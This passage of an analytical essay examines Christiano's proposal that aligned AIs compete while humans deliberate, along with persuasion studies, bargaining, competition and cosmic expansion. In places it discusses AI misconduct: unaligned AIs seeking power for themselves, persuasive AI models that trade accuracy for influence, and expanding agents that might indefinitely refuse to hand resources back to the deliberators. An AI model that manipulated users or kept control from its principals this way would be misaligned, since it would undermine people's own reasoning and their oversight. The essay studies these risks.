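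Christiano's preferred option is for Alice and Bob to delegate the competition to aligned AI systems, which reliably try to do what their users want. The AIs make money, fight wars and gather flexible influence while Alice and Bob think. Once Alice and Bob have a clearer sense of what they want, they tell the AIs how to use what they have won. Eventually the AIs would be so capable that Alice and Bob could add almost nothing to the competition, so they wouldn't fall behind by staying out.

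An unaligned AI would have the opposite effect. If the best way for Alice to compete were to build AIs that seek power for themselves, those AIs would compete with her as well as with Bob. The goals of the most capable AIs would then determine the future, whatever those goals happened to be. Christiano thinks that how people deal with their moral uncertainty shouldn't depend on which AI design makes the most money.

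He imagines the protected deliberators living fairly ordinary lives. Technology would make them less hungry and less sick, but they would change themselves slowly, even if they could quickly become much more intelligent. He says the kinds of moral change people trust most involve thinking and talking, gradually adjusting norms, and raising successive generations. He considers such a community important, whatever the AIs are doing elsewhere, because it would eventually decide what everything was for.

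The arrangement works only if the AIs can shield people from the effects of the competition. Three of those effects are hard to block because each reaches people through something deliberation needs.

### Persuasion

Alice and Bob can't deliberate well without talking to each other. Bob has had experiences that Alice hasn't, and he may know the best arguments for leaving stars alone because he takes the idea seriously. They also need to talk to resolve their disagreement, and Christiano adds that contact with other people helps everyone stay sane.

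The same conversations let Bob manipulate Alice by leaving out inconvenient facts, misleading her, or playing on her fears. If both worry about this, each has a reason to become smarter faster than the other, or to rely on an AI before it is trustworthy. In a larger community, people can also exploit the group's rules of debate or compete for everyone's attention. An aligned AI doesn't solve the problem, because it acts on what Alice wants, and Bob is trying to change what she wants. One commenter on the proposal pointed out that the user's intentions become a target in the conflict.

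Christiano, who credits Wei Dai with much of this analysis, suggests that Alice and Bob might deliberate separately for a long time. But then they couldn't learn from each other, and either might decide to treat the other as an enemy. To regain trust, they could share detailed records of how their views had developed, or each could join a new community built for that purpose. They might also agree not to manipulate each other, though any such rule would put somebody at a disadvantage. A ban on political advertising, for example, hurts people with a lot of money to spend on it. Christiano doesn't expect people to separate persuasion from deliberation completely, and he wishes he had a better account of how to deliberate well when the two are mixed.

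Another commenter feared that persuasion could become so powerful that people could not tell whether someone was arguing in good faith. Small groups whose members trusted one another could still deliberate, but outsiders would be afraid to listen to their conclusions. Even if one group found the right answer, it might be unable to convince the others.

### How persuasive AI already is

Recent experiments give some idea of how serious this problem could be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with either a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group discussed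 a non-political topic with an AI.

The human persuaders included professional charity canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved its audience relative to the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved theirs.

| Persuaders | Movement in the audience's views | AI's lead |
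|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Hackenburg's team then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. After this coaching the debaters moved people by 9.7 points, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. It normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and speed.

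The slower AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of people and AIs, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods, as the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that the partner had lied or made things up. An earlier paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues and similarly found that the training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

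This matters for decoupling because the number of claims somebody can produce depends on their resources. If Alice owns more computers than Bob and uses them to argue with his followers, the outcome will depend partly on who is winning the competition, and less on who is right. Limiting the length and speed of messages might remove much of that advantage. It would also suit the slow deliberation that Christiano has in mind, although somebody would have to enforce the limit.

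Chatbots can also change moral views, which are closer to what Alice and Bob are discussing. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people were randomly assigned to discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules or from what would produce the most wellbeing. The two groups started out alike, but each moved towards its chatbot's principles. Immediately afterwards the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and by 0.98 in their attachment to good consequences. Two weeks later the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Part of what these people believed about right and wrong was therefore due to chance, because it depended on which chatbot they were assigned.

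In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found something similar with 53 young people in Hong Kong, who rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. When a chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that made neutral conversation, so Teng's team concluded that they hadn't noticed its influence. The evidence is weaker than in the larger experiments. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat a test, although the team reports extra analyses that rule this out. Participants may also have noticed the chatbot's influence, since people can notice an attempt to persuade them without finding it especially convincing.

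These experiments don't show how persuasion would affect a debate that lasts for centuries. The effect of a single conversation mostly wears off. When Hackenburg's team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect. In the fourth study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. Four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

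Alice and Bob would talk more than once, though. Suppose each conversation moves Alice by d points, and a fraction r of any earlier movement is left by the time of the next conversation. If the effects simply add up, the total movement just after a conversation approaches

d / (1 − r).

With d at 12.9 points and one conversation every ten months, r is about 0.15 and the total levels off at about 15 points. With one conversation a month, and effects fading at the same steady rate, r is about 0.83 and the total would approach 74 points. Few people could move that far on a hundred-point scale, so the effects would have to stop adding up well before then, though nobody has measured where. Alice might also become more resistant with practice, or hear equally persuasive arguments from the other side.

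Participants in the experiments also had no AI adviser of their own to check what they heard. Protected deliberators would presumably have one, and good advice might leave them better informed than any earlier generation. Some of the AI models that Hackenburg's team tested were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate. Alice would need to know how accurate her adviser was, and the adviser itself would be very well placed to persuade her.

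### Bargaining after somebody has won

Even if Alice and Bob never mislead each other, they may still disagree after hearing all the arguments. They then have to compromise, and the terms depend on how much power each has.

Suppose Alice and Bob's combined resources are worth 1 if they work separately and 1.2 if they cooperate, and they agree to split the gain from cooperating equally. If they have equal power, each starts with 0.5 and ends up with 0.6. If Alice has won nine tenths of the resources in the competition, she ends up with 1.0 and Bob with 0.2. Bob can then apply his view that most stars should be left alone to only a sixth of what they have instead of half, although nobody has found anything wrong with that view.

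People think slowly, so a race can be decided before they finish deliberating. Christiano imagines Alice and Bob talking at a comfortable pace while their AIs compete as fast as possible. Long before Alice and Bob agree on anything, one of them has become vastly more powerful. At the start, both would have promised to treat the loser with respect, but the winner no longer has a selfish reason to make that promise. If they rush to compromise before the result is clear, they give up the slow deliberation that delegating the competition to AIs was meant to protect.

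A decent winner could try to undo the effect afterwards. Christiano suggests that Alice, once she has won and technology has advanced a great deal, could simulate what Bob would have done if he had won. If she did this carefully enough, she couldn't be sure that she had won, because she might be in a simulation Bob was running to decide how generously to treat her. She and the simulated Bob could then talk as if neither of them knew the result. Christiano admits that the idea is weird, and it also depends on Alice still wanting to be fair after she has won, a motive the simulation doesn't give her.

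He worries more about persuasion than about the balance of power, but the two problems make each other worse. If a compromise will reflect how much power each side has at the time, both sides have more reason to fight hard beforehand, including by changing the minds of the other side's supporters.

### When the AI has to ask

Alice's AI can keep her out of the competition only while it can tell what she wants. A commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that in a strange enough situation, Alice may not know what she wants, and the AI may be unable to infer it with any confidence. The AI then has to ask her, and she has to do more of the deliberating that delegation was supposed to protect from competition.

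Suppose Bob's AI offers to merge with hers into a single mind that pursues both of their goals, weighted by the resources each side brings. Her instructions to gather influence and keep her options open don't settle whether she should accept. She has to decide whether a share in somebody else's mind counts as her own influence, and whether the merged mind would still listen if she changed her views. If the AI thinks 10,000 times as fast as she does and she takes a day to answer, it waits for 27 years of its own thinking time, while a rival that wants only monuments might be able to answer at once.

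The commenter expected such questions to become more frequent, because technology would keep creating new possibilities and each side would gain by doing things the other had never thought of. Bob could even choose strange moves to force Alice to make moral decisions in a hurry. The commenter thought people would be overwhelmed fairly quickly unless something strongly limited the competition.

The AI could avoid some of these interruptions by choosing whatever is easiest to reverse, such as proposing a temporary alliance in the merger example. Or it could predict what Alice would say if she had time to think, and act on the prediction. Christiano allows for something like this in what he calls the weirdest cases, where an AI works out what humans would want without consulting any actual humans. But he doesn't expect people to agree to it until many years after it first becomes possible, when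 everyone is ready. In a race, Alice might have to agree much sooner, and her AI's predictions would then replace her own reflection on the strangest and perhaps most important questions.

### Whether good thinking survives without competition

In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, Wei Dai questioned the argument's assumption that people would think better if they were protected from competition. He suggested that human deliberation may have progressed this far only because of competition. On his account, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match European living standards. He thinks that without such pressure, societies can easily regress or drift at random, and that nobody knows how to prevent this.

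Dai described several ways this could happen. People use beliefs, like clothes, partly to show others what sort of person they are, so standards of argument may change as aimlessly as fashions do. New technology can also disrupt those standards without anyone intending it, as he thinks cable news and social media have done. And much of what people now think and say is meant to win status, allies and jobs by making them look intelligent or loyal. If AIs take over the competition for resources, that motive might weaken, and Dai didn't know what would happen to public debate without it.

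Christiano hadn't seen much evidence for the permanent decline that worried Dai. He noted that many stories of societies going backwards involve threats of violence or the failure of property rights, and a successful decoupling would protect people from both. Dai agreed that direct evidence about permanence is hard to get, since nobody can see into the far future, but he had observed decline in the present. In policy debates near him, people had begun to weigh arguments by the speaker's race or sex. People close to him, including one he had trusted with much of his money, had become unshakeably convinced that the 2020 American presidential election was stolen. These examples show that intelligent people can come to reason badly within a few years, but not that a society would keep reasoning badly for centuries. They also come from a society still full of competition.

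Christiano accepts part of the worry. He describes three kinds of people who would normally lose out to others but would keep all their resources under an ideal decoupling. The first doesn't care what happens to her resources and never wants to think seriously about it. The second belongs to a community whose habits of thought are so bad that it gets the facts wrong and reaches insane conclusions about how to use its wealth. The third is careless, and over a long enough time will probably build an unaligned AI or drive himself mad. Christiano says he is often grateful that some bad intellectual habits will probably become obsolete, and he finds it a bit scary to imagine that everyone else could only wait for people with such habits to give them up.

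Competition can expose these people's mistakes only when the mistakes put them at a disadvantage. A community that rejects basic physics will build bad rockets and lose territory, but it may lose nothing by being wrong about the moral value of untouched stars. Competition therefore corrects moral errors only to the extent that the same habits of thought also cause factual errors.

Suppose that out of 100 communities of equal size, 40 reason badly about everything, 20 reason well about facts but badly about ethics, and 40 reason well about both. At first, 60% of them are bad at ethics. Competition eliminates the 40 that get the facts wrong, which reduces the figure to a third. But if the 20 communities with bad ethics then grow 1% a year faster than the others because they skip moral precautions, they will make up 60% of the total again after about 110 years, and their share will keep rising.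 In this example, competition improves the average quality of moral thinking for about a century, then makes it worse than it was at the start. The numbers are invented, but an expansion race would last for billions of years, so even a much smaller growth advantage could have the same effect.

Christiano thinks careful deliberators could get some of the benefit of competition without taking part in it. They would look for choices that would make them lose in the outside world and ask themselves whether they still endorse those choices. He fears that most people aren't that careful, so he would like to keep some safe kinds of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live, and perhaps some temporary restrictions that people could escape by showing competence. He says he has no settled view on these questions, but overall he favours decoupling.

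### Whether competition produces good values

In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge took a more optimistic view of competition. He considered a future in which huge numbers of AIs compete and none takes over. He pointed out that fierce competition produced human beings, with all their values, whereas many people expect competition among AIs to destroy everything except the drive to gain resources.

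He argues that kindness, friendship and a sense of fairness evolved because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Anger at cheats has a similar origin, since cooperation lasts only if someone punishes those who exploit it. Competition also doesn't have to make everyone alike. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specializing in ways to counter it, which stops it from taking over.

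Millidge gives much less credit to slack, meaning freedom from competitive pressure. He thinks that in practice it mostly produces drift, though people often hope it will let them pursue what they really value. His reason is that most ways of moving away from an optimum are bad, and random changes lead to strange results that nobody wanted. If he is right, the protection itself endangers Alice and Bob's community.

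But drift away from competitive success isn't necessarily drift away from what is good. A bird that loses the ability to fly on an island without predators is less fit for the mainland, but it may still have a good life. Deliberators also don't have to change at random, because unlike genes they can notice a strange result, argue about it and change course. Millidge's argument is therefore strongest against a community that has slack and doesn't use it to think.

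He also says cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions. The competitors need roughly equal power, something to gain from working together, good communication, and memory of how others have behaved. They must also be unable to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, so that they rely on general rules such as not stealing.

A standard example from game theory shows why repeated contact matters. In each round, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. After each round, there is a probability w of another. Suppose your partner cooperates until you cheat once, then cheats forever. Always cooperating earns you an expected 3/(1 − w) points, while cheating from the start earns 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation is better only if w is more than one half.

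Neighbours who trade every day easily meet that condition. But two probes that reach the same star may never meet again, and news of a betrayal could take thousands of years to reach anyone who might punish it. The probes also have little to gain from each other if whoever lands first keeps the star. Competition at the frontier of an expansion race is therefore unlikely to encourage kindness as it did in people. Millidge's account would better fit a settled region where many communities live close together.

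In the online discussion of the talk, one commenter argued that no natural force, whether competition or slack, systematically produces goodness, a view that Carlsmith calls "deep atheism". Millidge mostly agreed. He replied that competition can produce goodness, and did so in human evolution, but that the result depends on the circumstances. He still thinks it possible that many kinds of competition lead to cooperation, though that cooperation might exclude humans and might not rest on anything we would call good values.

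Other commenters explained how the two could diverge. One observed that people have learned to cooperate with others of similar power, but that their treatment of other animals is not encouraging. Another distinguished agents who care about a friend for the friend's own sake from agents who have worked out that friendly behaviour benefits them. Both kinds behave alike while cooperation is useful, but the second kind will betray its allies once cooperation stops being useful. Competition among highly capable AIs might favour the second kind, because such agents can adjust whenever circumstances change.

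The persuasion experiments raise the same problem for ideas. If the side that makes more claims wins an argument whether or not the claims are accurate, a long contest between persuaders will select for the number of claims they make. Dai's history of the Enlightenment describes a luckier case, in which better reasoning also helped societies build better ships and weapons, but a debate about what to do with a galaxy has no such practical test.

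### How much bad deliberation might cost

Dai asked Christiano how much of the future's potential value people will lose by failing to deliberate correctly. Dai was thinking of people who never give up a bad idea, or who let others talk them into one and then ask their AIs to lock it in. He guessed the loss would easily exceed 50%.

Christiano guessed about 10% from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and a further 10% from "hard" ones. He thought the discipline of competition might address a significant part of the easy failures, perhaps half, but would do little about most of the hard ones. Both men were guessing, and neither showed a calculation.

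If Christiano's numbers are right, protected deliberation keeps about 80% of the potential value. Exposing people to competition would prevent half of the easy failures and raise this to about 85%, if competition did no harm of its own. On his numbers, persuasion, unequal bargaining and the other distortions would need to destroy only about 6% of that 85% for decoupling to be as good, and any more would make it better. We can't make the same comparison with Dai's number, because he didn't say how much of the loss competition would prevent.

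These losses are also different from the ones that q measures, because a civilization that reflects at home before it expands can deliberate badly too. If bad deliberation halves the value of both options, it doesn't change which is better. Dai's pessimism therefore counts against deferral only if people deliberate worse during or after a race than they would have before it.

Much of the disagreement is about whether people who adopt a bad idea will eventually abandon it. Dai thought Christiano's numbers implied that almost everyone would, and asked what mechanism would cause this. Christiano had said that the main danger behind his first 10% was that people could lock in a flawed view before anyone corrected it. He was therefore most inclined to restrict certain kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible.

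A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that in each century a community with a bad idea has a probability c of abandoning it and a probability k of locking it in. The chance that it locks the idea in before abandoning it is

k / (c + k).

If k is 1%, the chance is 10% when c is 9% and 50% when c is 1%. Two people could therefore agree on k, the rate at which communities make irreversible commitments, and still reach estimates as far apart as Dai's and Christiano's. Restrictions that made such commitments ten times rarer would reduce the 10% to about 1% and the 50% to about 9%, so in this model Christiano's remedy helps even if people correct their mistakes slowly.

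The model leaves out the random drift that worries Dai, in which people who give up one bad idea can pick up another. If communities adopt bad ideas as fast as they abandon them, about half of the communities will be wrong at any given time, however long they deliberate. So delaying lock-in helps only if people get better at telling good ideas from bad ones over time, and Dai doubts they will without competition.

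## Turning from expansion to reflection: timing, resources and distance

Even good deliberation achieves nothing if the probes never stop spending their resources on the race, or if the conclusions never reach the distant settlements. A civilization that expands first therefore has to decide in advance when its settlements should stop racing and whose conclusions they should then act on.

### Settlers behind the frontier

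In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson models the outer edge of a wave of settlers about a million years from now. He assumes that technology has stopped improving and that everyone has it. Resources lie in oases such as stars, with almost nothing in between, and neighbouring oases gain little by working together. Seeds can cross several light years but not a million in one flight, and most fail on the way. He gives these assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants.

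In this model the home system loses control of the frontier early. While home is still growing or inventing quickly, it can overrun colonists who break its rules. Once it slows down, every light year between home and the frontier makes a reprisal harder. Home can't expect to enforce a later order for the leading settlers to stop, so it has to build the stop into them before they leave.

As in Hanson's earlier model, only the fastest settlers remain at the leading edge. They launch new seeds only when local growth begins to slow. At the edge of a galaxy they stay longer, to save up for the emptier space ahead. (A civilization that wanted its probes to think during the race could use these stops, since the probes would be waiting anyway.)

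Most settlers eventually fall behind through bad luck. If the competition has been mild, they carry on much as before. Hanson thinks intense competition is more likely, and it favours settlers who will try anything to get back to the front, because lineages that give up easily leave few descendants there. These settlers would give up a safe, moderate speed for a small chance of a very high one. Settlers who have fallen behind also arrive late at each new site, find the best places taken, and have to spend more resources on watching, fighting and steering, which slows them further.

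A colony can still leave a few settlers behind with a tiny part of its resources, and this will hardly hurt its lineage in the race. Hanson argues that these settlers decide what the region becomes. If settled stars are five light years apart and one colony in a thousand leaves such a group, the groups are about 50 light years apart. At a tenth of light speed, the groups could reach every abandoned star between them in about 500 years.

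The earlier a group stays put, the more of the surrounding abandoned sites it can take, and latecomers can't gain by driving it out. So a second contest takes place behind the frontier, and it rewards stopping early. If a civilization's probes chase the front for too long, its neighbours may already have filled the region it meant to use.

This is fairly encouraging for deferral, because selection works only weakly against leaving someone behind to reflect, though it doesn't favour reflection either. Hanson expects the strategies of those who stay put to be somewhat arbitrary, depending on details of how the settlers' behaviour is encoded. An intention to reflect could therefore survive, but so could unrelated aims such as building monuments.

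### When to stop

A settlement that cares what its resources are finally used for has to weigh expansion against keeping what it has. Say it holds R units and spends x of them on expansion, which wins an expected G(x) units elsewhere, after subtracting whatever the new settlements spend in turn. Its side ends up with

R − x + G(x).

Spending one more unit on expansion leaves the settlement with one unit less and raises its expected gain by G′(x). The settlement should therefore keep expanding while G′(x) is greater than 1 and switch to reflection when it falls below 1.

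For example, a settlement with 1,000 units might be aiming at the last unclaimed system nearby, which also holds 1,000. Each probe costs one unit and has a 10% chance of arriving. The nth probe makes a difference only if all the earlier ones failed, so it adds an expected

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1)

units. That comes to 100 for the first probe, 1.08 for the 44th and 0.97 for the 45th. The settlement should send 44 probes and keep more than 95% of its stock. Earlier in the race the same target would be worth more, because its own probes could go on to claim other systems. If it led to a thousand systems of that size, the settlement should send 110.

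Hanson's mathematical model gives no value to keeping resources. A newly landed seed is worth the best total it can achieve through later seeds that found their own colonies. Resources are useful only for reaching the next oasis, so settlers who followed the model's optimal strategy would never switch from expansion to reflection.

For settlements that follow the switching rule, the time to stop expanding may come soon after the frontier has passed. If the frontier advances at an average of 90% of light speed, including stops, and a probe in flight travels at 95%, a probe launched from 100 light years behind must fly 1,900 light years without refuelling to catch up. If half of the remaining probes fail every 500 light years, about 7% get that far. A probe launched from 1,000 light years behind must fly 19,000 light years, and about one in 275 billion survives.

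Suppose a foothold at the front is worth a million times the resources needed for a probe, counting everything its successors could claim. Then chasing stops being worthwhile about 520 light years behind the front, a little less than 600 years after it passed. If the foothold were worth a million times more, that distance would only double. The figures are invented, but the chance of catching up falls so steeply that even an enormous prize delays the switch to reflection only modestly. Most settlements could stop racing tens of billions of years before the last galaxy is taken.

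Those behind the front might still have reason to help it. On the earlier formula for a speed penalty, making a civilization's whole frontier a trillionth faster throughout the race would win it roughly ten million galaxies from a rival that started ten light years away. Burning one galaxy to do that would gain far more than it used up. But the help, whether energy or better star charts, has to catch up with the front. If the front is moving at 99% of light speed, a beam takes 100 years to close each light year of the gap.

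A civilization can apply the rule before deciding what to use its resources for, because both sides of the comparison are in the same units. But it needs some idea of whether doubling its resources would double their value. If a second galaxy adds less value than the first, expansion should stop earlier.

Stopping late also wastes relatively little energy. Millidge's *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) considers a probe that flies at 99.9% of light speed to a galaxy 15 billion light years away and lands about 50 billion years after launch. Nearly all the bright stars have burned out by then, but he estimates that a galaxy's stars use up only a few percent of the energy that an advanced civilization could extract from its matter, mostly by feeding it into spinning black holes. He also estimates that launching trillions of probes over a few thousand years, with 100 to 1,000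 sent to each galaxy to allow for losses, would take about 0.1% of the Sun's output. Millidge warns that he isn't a physicist and may have made mistakes. If he is roughly right, a civilization that postpones reflection will still have plenty of energy left, provided that its successors don't use it up for a slight advantage.

### What a programmed switch leaves open

Hanson objected that competing first and stopping later takes a lot of foresight and self-control, and Shulman replied that a designer can program self-control into a probe. That is a good reply about self-control, because waiting is hard for people who get hungry, bored and old, and a designer can leave all of that out of a probe. But Hanson's objection was also about foresight, and even a probe that is willing to stop has to work out when the race is over.

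A settlement could stop expanding once every star within, say, 1,000 light years shows signs of occupation. Its rivals would then gain by faking those signs, perhaps by leaving a simple beacon at each empty star and settling it later. If the settlement waited instead for a signal from home, a rival might forge one. A stopping date fixed before launch is the hardest to fake, but the founders would have to choose it when they knew least about the race.

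A settlement loses little by stopping somewhat too early or too late, because near the right stopping point each extra unit spent brings in about one unit. In the example with 44 probes, a settlement that sent 30 or 60 instead would lose less than 20 units out of a combined 2,000. A crude rule is good enough if it reliably makes the settlement stop at some point, since a settlement that never stops loses everything it holds.

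The thinkers can also begin deliberating as soon as a site is secure, because deliberation needs very little energy compared with a star's output. Only the release of the remaining resources has to wait until someone certifies that the race is over.

That release depends on agents built for a different purpose. Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it and from the things valued. When someone hires a security guard to protect their children, the employer supplies the values, the guard supplies the labour, and the children are what is valued. In a settlement, the expanding agents would be the guard and the deliberators would be the employer, but this guard would control every factory and weapon and would have had no contact with the employer for a very long time.

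Supporting the thinkers would take almost none of the expanders' resources, but acting on the thinkers' conclusions might mean giving up everything the expanders have gathered. Expanders who had come to value guarding for its own sake could therefore support the thinkers indefinitely and keep judging that it was not yet safe to act on their conclusions. Carlsmith himself doubts that a mind's goals are as separate from its skill at pursuing them as this picture assumes.

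Designers could try to avoid the handover by giving one agent both jobs. Like Shulman's Eudaimonians, it would value the eventual use of the resources from the start and treat expansion only as a means. Designers could instead give a separate group of caretakers physical control of part of each site from landing. The caretakers would be safer if the expanders changed their minds, but setting aside a large share too early would slow the site's growth. Hanson's stay-put settlers suggest that the share could be tiny. If the expanders moved on and left resources behind, caretakers who started with a millionth of the site's resources and doubled their holdings every ten years from then on would control the whole site in about 200 years.

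### What it costs to hold territory

A settlement can't release its resources for other uses if it needs them all for defence. Hanson assumes that it won't need them all. In his model, even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need to take it. He allows that an attacker might have enough resources for weapons that can destroy an oasis from far away, although using them would win the attacker no resources.

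In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), Millidge considers a war between two equally advanced civilizations, one filling the Milky Way and the other filling Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Lasers powered by whole stars could destroy a planet without warning, but the attackers' targeting data would be five million years out of date by the time the beams arrived, so anything that moved at random would be almost impossible to hit. Projectiles flying near light speed could correct their aim on the way, but the defenders would only have to nudge them off course, which takes far less energy than launching them. Invasion ships would have to brake for thousands of years in full view of the defenders and then, with no supplies of their own, fight an enemy with an established industry.

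Millidge concludes that a prepared galaxy would be extremely hard to conquer and that an attacker would usually use more resources than it could gain. A civilization of paperclip makers, for example, would end up with more paperclips by staying at home. He assumes that known physics holds and that the defenders are as capable as the attackers and thoroughly suspicious of them.

Distance accounts for much of the defender's advantage. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg gives the example of a missile fired at someone on Mars, who has months to move out of the way. Between neighbouring stars, or factions that share a galaxy, Millidge expects defence to keep only a small advantage. Suppose a defender must spend a fraction k of whatever its attacker spends. If a rival of equal size spends half its resources on the war, the defender loses 0.5% of its own when k is 1%, but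 40% when k is 80%. A civilization that has split a galaxy with its rival may therefore stay heavily armed long after there is nothing left to claim.

Defence also slows down thinking. In Millidge's account, the fastest and most powerful minds need to be compact, but a safe civilization scatters itself across billions of moving habitats. A deliberating community spread over one light year would wait two years for each question and answer. That delay would be crippling in a race between inventors, but it might be tolerable for moral reflection, since 10,000 exchanges would take only 20,000 years.

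Millidge sets aside a more serious problem, which is that an enemy could attack with ideas. He assumes that the defenders are unified and constantly correct one another's errors, so that hostile ideas can hardly take hold. But a civilization that wants its successors to reflect has to let new ideas change their minds, and an enemy that can't break in with projectiles can use that openness.

Shulman thought that the need for defence might interfere with very slow projects, such as drawing energy from a system over trillions of years, but that a threatened civilization could at least use its resources quickly on computation. This fallback suits people who already know what they want to compute, but people still deliberating under threat would have to choose between using their resources hastily and risking their loss.

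A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that unrestrained Locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20%, based on an 80% chance that space is defence-dominant. The commenter assumed that Locusts would do little harm if it is and take nearly everything if it isn't, so the estimate depends heavily on that probability. At even odds, the loss would be about half the future's value. The calculation also leaves out any losses in a defence-dominant universe, where Locusts could still win some territory by expanding faster than others at the frontier. The commenter wanted serious safeguards wherever defence turns out to be weak, and for as long as its strength is unknown.

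Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that space warfare is defence-dominant, and their confidence surprises him. If they are wrong, he expects an arms race, which would be especially hard to end because agents with locust-like values would enjoy building the weapons. Millidge's analysis gives their view some support at the scale of galaxies, but it is one person's reasoning about machines nobody has built. It is also much less reassuring about the early stage of a race, when rivals live a few light years apart.

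### How far behind the answer can be

Suppose that the race goes well and the deliberators at home reach a conclusion. Their message travels at the speed of light, so it gains on the probes. If a probe travels at a fraction v of light speed, it reaches a site d light years away after d/v years. A message that leaves T years after the probe arrives T + d years after the probe's launch. The message gets there first if

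T < d × (1/v − 1).

T can be up to about 10 million years for a site a billion light years away and a probe travelling at 99% of light speed. The table gives the limit for other cases.

| Distance to the site | Probe at 50% of light speed | Probe at 90% | Probe at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 10 years | 1.1 years | 37 days |
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | 2.5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |
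| 1 billion light years | 1 billion years | 110 million years | 10 million years |

If a civilization launches its probes at 99% of light speed and then reflects at home for 10,000 years, as MacAskill imagined, its conclusions can overtake every probe going more than about a million light years. Nearly all the galaxies within reach are farther away than that. Settlers closer to home have to wait after landing, but never longer than the deliberation took. The settlers therefore have to leave the resources mostly untouched until they hear from home, but they don't have to keep a promise to start reflecting billions of years from now.

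But if a message arrives before the probe, nothing is there to receive it. The earliest message a settlement can pick up after landing leaves home d × (1/v − 1) years after the probe. For the site a billion light years away, home would still have to be transmitting 10 million years after launch. With the one-in-a-million yearly risk of destruction used earlier, home's chance of lasting that long is about one in 22,000. Probes could instead listen for the message as it overtakes them in flight, if they can keep a receiver working, or nearer settlements could store the message and repeat it.

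This calculation ignores cosmic expansion, which eventually cuts off contact with distant colonies. The event horizon is now 16.5 billion light years away and draws closer by about one light year per year, so conclusions from home will reach a colony 15 billion light years away only if they are sent within roughly the next billion and a half years.

Replies to home become impossible at a much shorter distance. Millidge estimates that probes travelling at 90% of light speed could reach about 15 billion light years, but that home could receive an answer only from those that settle within about 7.5 billion. Ord's horizon gives nearly the same figures. The nearer region has half the radius, so it contains only an eighth of the reachable volume. Colonies in the rest can receive messages from home for a while, but any questions they send back about those messages will never arrive.

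The limit on replies also means that one moral question has to be answered early. Millidge distinguishes probes that build independent civilizations from probes that turn a galaxy's matter into energy and beam it home. Beaming wastes energy and works worse the longer it is delayed, so he puts the useful range at about 5 billion light years, which contains between 1% and 8% of the reachable mass and energy. A colony near the edge of that range would have to start quickly and work fast. Whether to beam energy home depends on whether good lives matter in places that can never again affect the people at home. Founders who postpone this question for too long will have decided against beaming by default, because the energy can no longer reach home.

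### One deliberation or many

With contact this limited, the founders can have moral reflection done at home on everyone's behalf, let each colony do its own, or send every colony the same procedure to run.

Central reflection keeps the civilization morally united, because colonies that only carry out conclusions have no reason to drift apart. The founders can also protect one group of deliberators more easily than billions of groups. But one mistake or successful manipulation at home would spread to every galaxy that trusts the signal. The deliberators also have to reach their conclusions without evidence from most of the places where those conclusions apply. A distant colony might find a kind of mind that nobody at home had imagined and that its instructions do not cover.

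If each colony reflects separately, it can take account of what it finds, and a rival who corrupts one deliberation gains only one colony. Suppose each deliberation has a 60% chance of reaching a good answer. Central reflection then gives a 60% chance that the whole territory goes well and a 40% chance that none of it does, while many independent deliberations make it nearly certain that about 60% goes well. The average is the same, but separate reflection is better for a civilization that mainly wants to avoid losing everything, or that thinks the first billion good galaxies matter more than the second billion.

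The deliberations might not be independent, though, since colonies with the same founders and machine designs could share the same flaws. In the extreme case, their answers would be no more varied than a single answer from home. If the colonies do differ, each may think many of the others have wasted their galaxies, and colonies too far apart to exchange replies couldn't discuss it.

Settlers could reflect together within a group of galaxies, which gravity holds together. Millidge thinks a colony could settle its whole group within a few hundred million years. Its members could then compare conclusions for as long as they liked, though each exchange would take up to several million years. A group is therefore a natural unit for local reflection, because it can contain many independent communities and the expansion of the universe never cuts them off from one another.

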